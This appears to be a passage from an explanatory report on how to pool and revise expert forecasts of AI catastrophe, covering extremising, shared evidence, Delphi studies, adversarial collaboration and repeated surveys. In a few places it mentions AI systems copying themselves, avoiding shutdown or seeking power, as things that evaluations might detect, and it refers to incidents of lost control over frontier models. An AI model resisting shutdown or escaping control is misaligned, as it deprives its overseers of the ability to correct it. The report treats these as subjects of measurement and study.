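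If the fifth expert had said 4% while the others still said 5.7%, the combined estimate would be 16%. Her higher estimate lowers the combined one because it implies that the public evidence was stronger and the others' private evidence was weaker. The weights still sum to one, so the combined estimate counts a new public report once, even if the report moves all five experts' estimates.

Negative weights can also arise when combining date forecasts. Suppose one expert's errors have a standard deviation of five years, another's have a standard deviation of ten, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are 4/3 for the more accurate expert and −1/3 for the other. If they forecast 2040 and 2046 respectively, the best estimate is 2038. The errors they share are larger for the less accurate expert, so his later date suggests that 2040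 is also a little too late.

*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) cites a finding that weights chosen to minimise variance are likely to turn negative when forecasts are highly correlated. Few organisers should use negative weights, because the correlations are hard to estimate well. Ten experts have 45 pairwise correlations, which an organiser would have to estimate from whatever questions the experts have answered before. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains that errors in these estimates can make the combined forecast worse than one that ignores correlation. Forbidding negative weights is a reasonable compromise, and *A theoretical comparison* shows that it has the same effect as shrinking some of the estimated correlations.

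### Extremising

Moving a pooled probability further from a baseline, to make up for private information that averaging dilutes, is called extremising. The formula with the effective number of experts is one version. More generally, the organiser chooses a factor a and calculates

extremised log odds = baseline + a × (pooled log odds − baseline)

An extremising factor *a* of 1 leaves the pooled estimate unchanged. Forecasters often use 50% as the baseline, where the log odds are zero, so extremising multiplies the pooled log odds by *a*.

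*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) shows that an average represents shared information correctly and private information too weakly, contrary to the objection that averages count shared information too many times. Raising the factor gives private evidence more weight but also counts the shared evidence more than once. In the example of the four experts, a factor of 2.16 produces the correct 33% because counting the public report 2.16 times offsets counting each private item only 0.54 times.

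Extremising, which means pushing an averaged probability towards 0% or 100%, has a good record on geopolitical questions. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) found that it makes averaged probabilities match reality better. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) fitted a one-parameter formula to data from more than 1,300 experts. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, the paper estimated the best extremising factor at between 1.16 and 3.92, and the formula scored better than the mean and the median.

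Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, tried to derive the amount of extremising from how much information forecasters share. In their model, an event happens or not depending on the total of many tiny positive and negative pieces of information, and each forecaster sees some of them. If any two forecasters share a proportion λ of what each knows, the correct extremising factor contains the term n/(1 + (n − 1)λ), which has the same form as the effective number of experts. The factor also grows with the amount that each forecaster knows.

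Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested their model on forecasts by 44 superforecasters of 123 events, 23 of which happened. For each event, they estimated how much the forecasters' information overlapped from the forecasts alone. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for averaging log odds and 0.132 for the simple average (lower is better). This is a modest improvement on a small set of questions, but it fits another result they report, that forecasts from teams of superforecasters, who share what they find, often need little or no extremising. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) draws the same contrast between close collaborators and people with widely different sources.

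### The choice of baseline

For a small AI risk, extremising away from 50% can be badly misleading. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Factors from 1.16 to 3.92 would turn that into anything from 3.2% down to 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The lower figure would be justified only if the researchers had all started at 50% and then found largely separate evidence of safety. It is more plausible that they started low and read many of the same arguments. Using a different baseline can even reverse the direction of the correction:

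| Baseline | Pooled 5% after extremising with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 21.5% |
| 0.1% | 73% |

*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) explains that, strictly speaking, extremising should move a forecast away from a prior probability, not simply towards the nearer of 0% and 100%. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar used 50% as the prior because it seemed as uninformative as possible, and left other priors for later work. A commenter on *Aggregating forecasts* suggests using the historical base rate, since all the forecasters can look it up, but there is no such rate for AI catastrophe.

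The baseline should include all the evidence that the experts share, so even a good base rate would not be enough. For the four experts at 5.7%, the baseline is 2.9%, the probability someone would assign after reading only the public report. Each expert's private evidence doubles the odds from that baseline, and multiplying this shift in log odds by 4 gives the correct 33%. The same factor gives 93% from a baseline of 1%, and about 0.001% from a baseline of 50%.

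If the baseline stays fixed during later revisions and the extremising factor is 2, a new public report with a likelihood ratio of 3 will move the extremised estimate as though its ratio were 9. To avoid this, the organiser should move the baseline by the same ratio whenever shared evidence arrives. If the panel members have all read the same reports and know nothing else, the pooled estimate will then equal the baseline, and extremising will change nothing.

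Choosing the factor is also difficult because organisers usually fit it to past questions. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested an approach based on a theoretical result by Eric Neyman and found that it performed well on data from the forecasting site Metaculus. That is useful evidence for questions that resolve, such as next year's benchmark scores, but it doesn't show how much private evidence lies behind a 5% estimate of catastrophe.

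### One evaluation, many revisions

A single widely read evaluation can move many forecasters at once. For example, an estimate from the evaluation group METR moved the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. If fifty experts revise in the same direction within a month because they are all responding to the same test, their revisions reflect one new piece of evidence rather than fifty. The reliability of that evidence depends on how well the testers did their work.

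Evaluations can have this problem too. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a patient who takes several tests for the same disease. If two of the tests tend to give false positives together, a patient who treats them as independent will update too far. Two AI evaluations that use the same tasks, or the same method of judging answers, could also make the same mistakes.

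The spread of opinion on the panel does not reveal a shared mistake, because a report that everyone interprets in the same way shifts all their log odds by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The four experts in the central example agreed perfectly, but if the report turned out to be worthless, they would all have to go back from 5.7% to 2.0%.

When experts revise their estimates in the same direction, that is a sign that the cause was shared. Suppose shared and private evidence are both weak, and each typically moves an expert's log odds by the same amount, up or down. Averaging the experts' revisions tends to cancel the effects of private evidence, but not those of shared evidence. In a simple normal model, shared evidence then accounts for about 80% of the average movement with four experts and 99% with a hundred.

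Leifer and Spekkens (2011), in *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states*, note that another person's agreement should increase one's confidence only if that person's reasons are valid and independent of one's own. After a famous test result, experts' reasons are usually not independent.

Experts' estimates can also become correlated when experts defer to each other's published numbers. Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes a date for AGI, and nine others each report the midpoint between that date and their own independent estimate. The average of the ten reports gives the well-known forecaster a weight of 55% and each of the others 5%. Even if all ten began with independent information of equal quality, this average is only about as precise as the average of three independent experts. If the well-known forecaster later moves the date four years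 earlier, and the others adjust their midpoints without learning anything else, the average moves by 2.2 years, compared with 0.4 if they had not deferred.

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) models experts who each see some of the others' initial forecasts, combine them with their own, and report the result to a decision maker who doesn't know who saw what. The combined forecast stays unbiased but can lose precision. The loss is smallest when every expert sees the same number of forecasts. Among sparse networks, it is largest when everyone is connected only to one central person. Public debate about AI risk is probably closer to the second pattern, because a few people's numbers are widely quoted. Fernandes assumes that experts correctly combine the forecasts they see, so deference in practice may do more damage. Discussion within a panel can also spread one person's influence,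 though participants can at least ask for reasons.

### What an organiser can do about it

The most direct remedy is to ask each expert for a probability and for the likelihood ratio they assign to a named piece of shared evidence. If the four experts in the central example each give a probability of 5.7% and a likelihood ratio of 3 for the shared report, the organiser can divide out that ratio, leaving a ratio of 2 for each expert's remaining evidence, and calculate a combined probability of 33%. But this works only if the organiser knows the experts' common prior and has named all the important shared evidence. The calculation will treat any other shared evidence as private and count it four times.

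Small errors also compound. If the experts gave the report a ratio of 2 when it should be 3, the answer would be 62% instead of 33%. With a hundred experts, overstating each private ratio by 10% would multiply the final odds by almost 14,000. So on a large panel, it is safer to revise the previous group figure by applying the elicited ratio to it once than to try to reconstruct everyone's private evidence.

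Organisers can also ask experts to predict the average answer of the others. An expert in the central example knows the prior and the public report, but not what the others have found privately. If private evidence is equally strong in either direction, she should predict an average of about 3%, while her own estimate is 5.7%. The gap between the two numbers indicates roughly how much private evidence she has, and an organiser who used it would reach about 32%. However, people may assume that others think as they do, which makes their private evidence look weaker than it is. AI experts have also seen earlier surveys, so they may repeat the last published median.

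Organisers can ask experts to list the sources behind their estimates, and which of them changed their minds. This takes little effort, and it would show if forty of fifty revisions cited the same evaluation. However, experts who use different sources can still give similar estimates. In the model that Broomell and Budescu use, each expert's estimate is a weighted average of several cues. If one expert averages five cues, another averages five different ones, and any two of the ten cues have a correlation of 0.5, the two estimates have a correlation of 0.83. Reading more widely would make the estimates more alike, because the peculiarities of any one source would have less effect on each average.

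Recruiting experts with different evidence is often better than adding more who share the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu cite a formula from Robin Hogarth for how closely a panel's average correlates with the truth. If four experts' estimates each correlate at 0.5 with the truth and at 0.6 with one another, their average correlates at 0.60 with the truth. The average of four slightly worse experts, at 0.45 each, reaches 0.65 if their estimates correlate at only 0.3 with one another. A panel of machine-learning researchers estimating AI risk could therefore add people who test models, investigate incidents or study how governments respond to emergencies.

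Experts who disagree may have read the same material and weighed it differently, so disagreement does not show that they have different evidence. Some of the most useful private evidence may be inside AI companies, whose employees may not be free to discuss it. They could still report a probability that takes it into account, but others could not check the evidence, and an organiser would have to decide how far to trust an estimate from someone with a commercial interest in the answer.

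## Revision through feedback and discussion

Experts who hold different evidence can share it and then estimate again. Researchers usually arrange this in rounds a few weeks apart within one study. Because the world hardly changes between the first answer and the last, most of any revision must be a response to the other participants.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names, each expert keeps or changes their answer, and the cycle repeats. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used the method, anonymity is meant to reduce conformity and the influence of status, and repeated rounds are meant to reduce artificial disagreement, which arises when people misunderstand a definition or answer without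 enough thought.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* describes a modified Delphi procedure as part of the protocol. The steps below follow Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, and each guards against a common problem.

| Step | Problem it guards against |
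|---|---|
| Organisers recruit a diverse group | Everyone has the same evidence and the same blind spots |
| Each expert investigates alone and gives a private estimate | People anchor on whoever speaks first |
| Organisers show the experts how the estimates compare | Nobody notices that others read the question differently |
| A facilitator leads a discussion | A fact known to one person stays with that person |
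| Each expert gives a second, anonymous estimate | People agree in public to avoid friction |
| Organisers combine the second estimates | The most persistent member negotiates the result |

### Learning from the group and moving towards it

An expert may revise because a colleague supplied a fact or a reason she lacked, or because she saw that her number was far from everyone else's. The earlier panel, with estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, could revise in either way. In one version of the second round, every expert moves halfway, in log odds, towards the group's average. In the other, the expert at 40% describes an incident only she knew about, and the other four apply a likelihood ratio of 4.

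| First estimate | After moving halfway to the group | After learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 30.8% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 40% |
| Mean: 11.6% | 7.1% | 19.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds: 5.7% | 5.7% | 15.5% |

The spread of estimates narrows in both versions, and it narrows more in the version where no expert learned anything. The mean also falls by more than a third in that version, so an organiser who published it would report a lower risk without any evidence for it. The geometric mean of odds does not change, but that is not a reliable test for conformity, because it can also stay the same when two experts exchange opposite pieces of evidence.

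Moving toward agreement can make individual experts more accurate on average without improving the group's answer. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2035, 2050 and 2065, and it arrives in 2040. Their average, 2050, is ten years late. If the first and third move halfway to the average, to 2042.5 and 2057.5, the typical individual error shrinks and the spread halves. The average is still ten years late, but a reader who took the spread as a measure of uncertainty would be more confident in that average.

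An expert can sensibly move towards the group's answers, but this makes the second-round answers less independent, so the organiser should keep the first-round answers as well. To find out why people moved, the organiser could randomly divide the panel into thirds before the second round and show one third only the others' numbers, another only the others' reasons, and the last nothing.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

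Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran three Delphi rounds in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. In later rounds they saw histograms of the panel's answers, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

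By the end, the panel gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives such combined results without comparing them across rounds, so it is unclear whether that figure rose or fell after feedback, or whether the experts moved closer to agreement. At the end they still disagreed about severity, most of all over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, misalignment and the centralisation of power, which have no historical base rates, than about risks such as cybercrime.

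The experts' comments show several kinds of revision. One participant raised their scores for competition between AI developers after reading others' comments and reflecting that cutting corners on safety could lead to severe harm. Another raised several vulnerability ratings "despite the low rating from experts", moving away from the group. A third wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The researchers chose these excerpts to illustrate the range of reasoning, so the excerpts don't show how often people learned, conformed or held firm.

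Some comments were about the question itself. One expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would reach the $100 billion threshold for "catastrophic", even if society was flourishing. A colleague who had been thinking only of mass deaths might raise their estimate after reading this, even though they had learned only what the scale covers and nothing new about AI.

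Even a round-by-round comparison would leave the cause of any change uncertain:

- Every participant received feedback, so there is no group whose answers show what a second attempt alone would do.
- Numbers and reasons arrived together, which makes learning hard to separate from conformity.
- The survey form already contained each person's earlier answers, which makes leaving them alone the easiest choice.
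- A fifth of the panel left before the end. If people with unusual views were likelier to leave, the spread would narrow without anyone changing their mind.
- AI news continued during those months.

The published 95% interval around the 21.5% average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. The researchers calculated it by resampling the experts, so it shows how much the average depends on who took part. If feedback made the experts' estimates converge, the interval would narrow even if the average were badly wrong. The study's data are public, so anyone can measure how estimates moved between rounds, ideally starting with the people who completed all three.

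### Four months of persuasion

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar, it lasted four months, had four stages, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

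The two groups still disagreed on most questions, and most of all on AI. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system that could pass a set of demanding tests was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097, though only 23 or 24 of the 89 experts answered this question. The two ranges overlap for more than sixty years, so the groups' views on timelines were more compatible than their medians suggest.

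Outside opinions also influenced the forecasts. In its written arguments, one team cited the published timelines of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the forecasting site Metaculus, and suggested that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had studied the subject at length. Anyone who later pooled the tournament's estimates with Cotra's or Metaculus's would therefore count some of the same judgments twice.

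### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023, after the tournament, the institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. "Belief updating in AI-risk debates" (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes the project. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the results may not apply to experts with less settled views.

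Participants who were sceptical of AI risk and participants who were concerned about it read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell. In odds, the medians differed by a factor of 333 at the start and 208 at the end, so the gap in log odds shrank by only about 8%. Many participants did not attribute their revisions to the project's arguments.

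Near-term evidence seemed unlikely to do much better. The institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point. The best questions included whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress seemed much less useful, though people often discuss them.

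A coherent forecaster expects no change in her own estimate on average, so how much a test should be expected to narrow the gap between two experts depends on whose forecast of the result is used. Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 20% and the chance of a dangerous test result at 60%. She would move to 25% after a dangerous result and 12.5% after a reassuring one. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and the chance of a dangerous result at 20%, and would move to 0.4% or 0.05%. Under the concerned expert's forecast, the test narrows the gap by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. Under the sceptic's forecast, the average is 5 points, because she thinks a reassuring result is likely, and that result would lower the concerned expert's estimate.

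Whether a test result reduces experts' disagreement also depends on the scale used to measure it. In this example, a dangerous result widens the gap between their probabilities from 19.9 to 24.6 percentage points but reduces the ratio of their odds from 208 to 83. A reassuring result does the opposite. An organiser who promises that a future test will bring experts closer together should say which measure they mean.

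### Why argument moved so few people

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort is not a convincing explanation for their disagreement. The groups also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

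The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of severe outcomes, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Part of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about timing, so it helps to ask for the probability of the same outcome by several deadlines.

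Different priors explain some of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors must agree once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that this assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. If the two groups' priors differed, the gap between their estimates in log odds would have stayed the same even after arguments to which both groups gave equal weight.

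But priors are probably not the whole explanation, because the groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Different priors alone could produce some of this difference, but the sceptics also typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive and said that real demonstrations would change their views.

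Distrust of long arguments can turn moderate disagreements about each step into a huge gap between final estimates. If an argument for catastrophe has five steps, someone who gives each step a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 24%, while a sceptic who gives each step 25% arrives at 0.1%. These totals are close to the two groups' starting medians, although nobody has shown that participants reasoned this way. If discussion raised the sceptic's estimate for one step from 25% to 75%, her total would rise only to 0.3%.

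Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether the distrust of long arguments was justified. One warned that the concerned group might be making an exception for AI, unless they also trusted such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which takes a longer argument. A third answered that this does not make the argument more reliable, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That is a fair reason for a low starting estimate, but it doesn't identify the weak steps, which an organiser could find by asking both groups for a probability at each step.

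There may also be a social cause. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. If each member waits for the others, a group can keep its view even when several members privately doubt it, which is why anonymous second estimates are useful.

People in other fields are similarly stubborn. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run studies together that showed when each side's theory held. The AI participants had mostly arguments to share, and the events that might show which arguments were right were still years away.

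When two camps remain this far apart, a single pooled figure represents neither well. If every sceptic in a panel like this one gives a lower estimate than every concerned expert, the overall median lies between the highest sceptic's estimate and the lowest concerned expert's, and depends on those two estimates alone. Adding one more sceptic would lower the median to the highest sceptic's estimate. The organiser should publish a figure for each camp and revise them separately.

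## Repeating the same questions months or years later

The evidence about AI hardly changes between the rounds of a Delphi study. When researchers repeat a question after months or years, the evidence may have changed a lot, but so may the people who answer and the way they read the question.

Unless a survey is repeated, nobody can tell how far out of date its results are. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey on AI and national security from the Institute for Security and Technology, closed before several cybersecurity incidents involving a loss of control over frontier models. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure these incidents would have influenced the results, but measuring by how much would require a second survey.

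### Panels and repeated cross-sections

A panel is a group of people whom researchers question more than once. In a repeated cross-section, they instead draw new respondents each time from the same kind of population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in the past year.

When each survey has a different set of respondents, the median can move even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that in a field of 1,000 researchers, 600 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and 400 put it at 10%. If 15% of each group reply to the first survey, it gets 90 answers of 2% and 60 of 10%, so the median is 2%. By the second survey, AI safety has been in the news, and 25% of the more worried group reply, while the other group's response rate stays at 15%. There are now 90 answers of 2% and 100 of 10%, so the median is 10%.

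| | Replies of 2% | Replies of 10% | Overall response rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 90 | 60 | 15% | 2% |
| Second survey | 90 | 100 | 19% | 10% |

The median rises fivefold, which would be hard to predict from the small increase in the response rate. Organisers who compared only the people who answered both times would find no change. They could also correct the figures by weighting each group to match its true share of the field, but they usually know where people work and studied, not how worried they are.

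Panels also measure change more precisely than fresh samples do, because each person's lasting optimism or pessimism cancels out. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.8, surveying the same 264 people twice measures change as precisely as surveying two separate samples of 1,320 people each.

Members of a fixed panel drop out, and those who stay get practice at forecasting and read the published results of earlier waves. A panel recruited in 2025 also leaves out anyone who enters the field in 2027. Adding a small new sample to each wave would show whether the panel's views had diverged from those of other experts.

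### The AI researcher surveys of 2022 and 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) presents the best-known repeated cross-section of AI researchers. In mid-2022, Grace and colleagues invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part (a 17% response rate). In October 2023, they invited authors from six venues, and 2,778 took part (15%). Both surveys largely repeated one from 2016.

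| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, and then 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for specific abilities changed far less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both later surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The largest revisions were therefore to forecasts about the distant future, where respondents had the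 least feedback to learn from.

The four extra venues probably don't explain the 13-year shift, because the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Other changes in the makeup of the field are harder to rule out. In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. If the Asia-educated share of AI authors grows, the survey's overall date will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, Asia-educated researchers responded at only 84% of the average rate in 2023.

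Some people also decline to take part because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who refused in 2023 because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If similar people refuse every time, each survey's estimates will be biased, but the measured change between surveys can still be accurate.

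Question framing had a larger effect than the passage of time. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Each survey combined answers to both versions, so the framing effect should mostly cancel out when the surveys are compared. If the 2023 survey had asked only for years, its headline date would have been 2040 instead of 2047. The shift towards earlier dates still looks real, because even the longer 2023 estimate of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

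The method of calculation has to stay the same too. Grace and colleagues calculated their headline dates by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers, averaging the curves (a linear pool), and finding the year in which the average reached 50%, not by taking the median of individual answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

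### Why the extinction estimates barely moved

While the dates moved closer, the estimated probability of extremely bad outcomes stayed the same or fell. The median was 5% in all three surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

Differences in who finished the survey may explain some of the fall. Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. But if everyone who didn't answer in 2022 had answered 0%, the mean that year would still have been 10.6%, so dropouts cannot explain the whole fall.

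The wording of the question is a more likely reason why earlier arrival dates did not raise the estimates. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and then judge its long-run effects. Someone who moved their forecast for its arrival from 2060 to 2047 had no need to change that answer, although their probability of a catastrophe by 2050 should have risen. An organiser who wants to know how timelines affect risk should therefore also ask about catastrophe by a fixed date.

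The median also changes slowly because many people give round numbers. If 35% of respondents answer below 5%, 30% answer exactly 5% and 35% answer above it, almost 15% of the sample can move from above 5% to below it without changing the median.

Two other questions show how much the wording matters. A random group estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second event is narrower, so it cannot be more likely than the first, but in both 2022 and 2023 the median estimate was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. An organiser who switched from the first question to the second would have reported that the risk had doubled.

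### Surveys that do not continue the series

A 2019 survey of 524 authors from the same two conferences found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable because the researchers had changed many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. Adding the 2% figure to the table above would make the risk appear to fall by more than half after 2016 and then recover by 2022.

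AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 with nearly the same questions, so it naturally continues the earlier surveys. In October 2025 the organisation still listed the results as "coming soon".

Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a policy preference, so it cannot be added to a series of probability or date estimates. Someone could favour a slowdown whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

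The closest question in the 2023 survey asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. "Somewhat slower" drew 30% and "much slower" 5%, for a total of 35%. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, but the difference between 35% and the later result of more than half cannot measure that shift, because the 2023 question had no option to stop and respondents had to assume that any change of speed affected all projects equally. That assumption matters a great deal to people who would support a slowdown only if rival companies and countries joined it.

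### LEAP's first repeated question

Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP as a panel. Its 339 experts include 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. The surveys began in June 2025 and should continue until 2028. Most waves cover a new subject, and the panel did not answer any question a second time until the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

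That question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

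The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, about nine months apart, and made the same comparison for the public:

| Mean expected level | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters began with lower expectations than the experts and closed about half the gap. Among the matched experts, 38% considered level 8 the most likely at first, and 53% did later. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

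Individual forecasts moved more than these averages, and in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9. At least 204 of the 264 participants must be experts, since LEAP has only 60 superforecasters, so the experts' average change has a margin of error of about 0.12. The rise of 0.20 is therefore unlikely to be due to individual noise. It could still reflect a shared change in how people read the scale, which doesn't precisely define a "technology of the century".

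### Was this too little movement for nine months of evidence?

A rise of 0.20 on a ten-point scale looks small for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on LEAP's fourth wave in late 2025, reported that AI benchmark results had exceeded most panellists' near-term expectations. People who keep underestimating near-term progress should probably raise their longer-range forecasts too.

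But rapid progress is a reason to revise only if it was faster than people expected. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a separate survey about 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Forecasters with that record had much less reason to change their minds about 2040.

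A rough calculation suggests that the average forecast would typically change by about a quarter of a point in nine months. In the eighth wave, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and the rest to lower levels. Treated as one person's beliefs, this distribution has a standard deviation of a little over one point and a variance of about 1.2. For a coherent forecaster, the expected squared change in the average equals the expected fall in variance. If uncertainty about 2040 disappears at a steady rate over fifteen years, nine months should remove about 5% of the variance, or 0.06, and the square root of 0.06 is about 0.25.

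The experts' rise of 0.20 and the superforecasters' 0.39 are both close to this figure. If those nine months should instead have resolved 15% of the uncertainty, because AI was at a turning point, the typical change would be about 0.4. The superforecasters' change would still look normal, but the experts would look somewhat slow to update. One change is not enough to show whether a group updates at the right rate, because even a coherent forecaster will sometimes barely revise an estimate and sometimes revise it a lot.

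Individual panellists seem to have changed their answers too much. Since 26% changed by more than a full point, the average squared change was at least 0.26, more than four times the 0.06 that steady learning would produce. Some may have overreacted to news. Others may give slightly different answers each time someone asks, and random error of about 0.6 points in each answer would be enough to produce all the large changes.

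LEAP's organisers could separate these explanations. They could ask a random tenth of the panel the same question again after two weeks, when little has happened, and treat the differences as an estimate of noise. They already have each panellist's full distribution, so they can compare the change in a panellist's forecast with that panellist's own uncertainty instead of the group's. Further waves would best test whether the panel reacts too slowly. If the average rises by another 0.2 each time, and the earlier waves made that rise predictable, the panel was too slow. To judge a single revision, the organisers would need to know what panellists had expected to see by spring 2026 and what they had thought each result would imply about 2040.

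### A question about votes instead of probabilities

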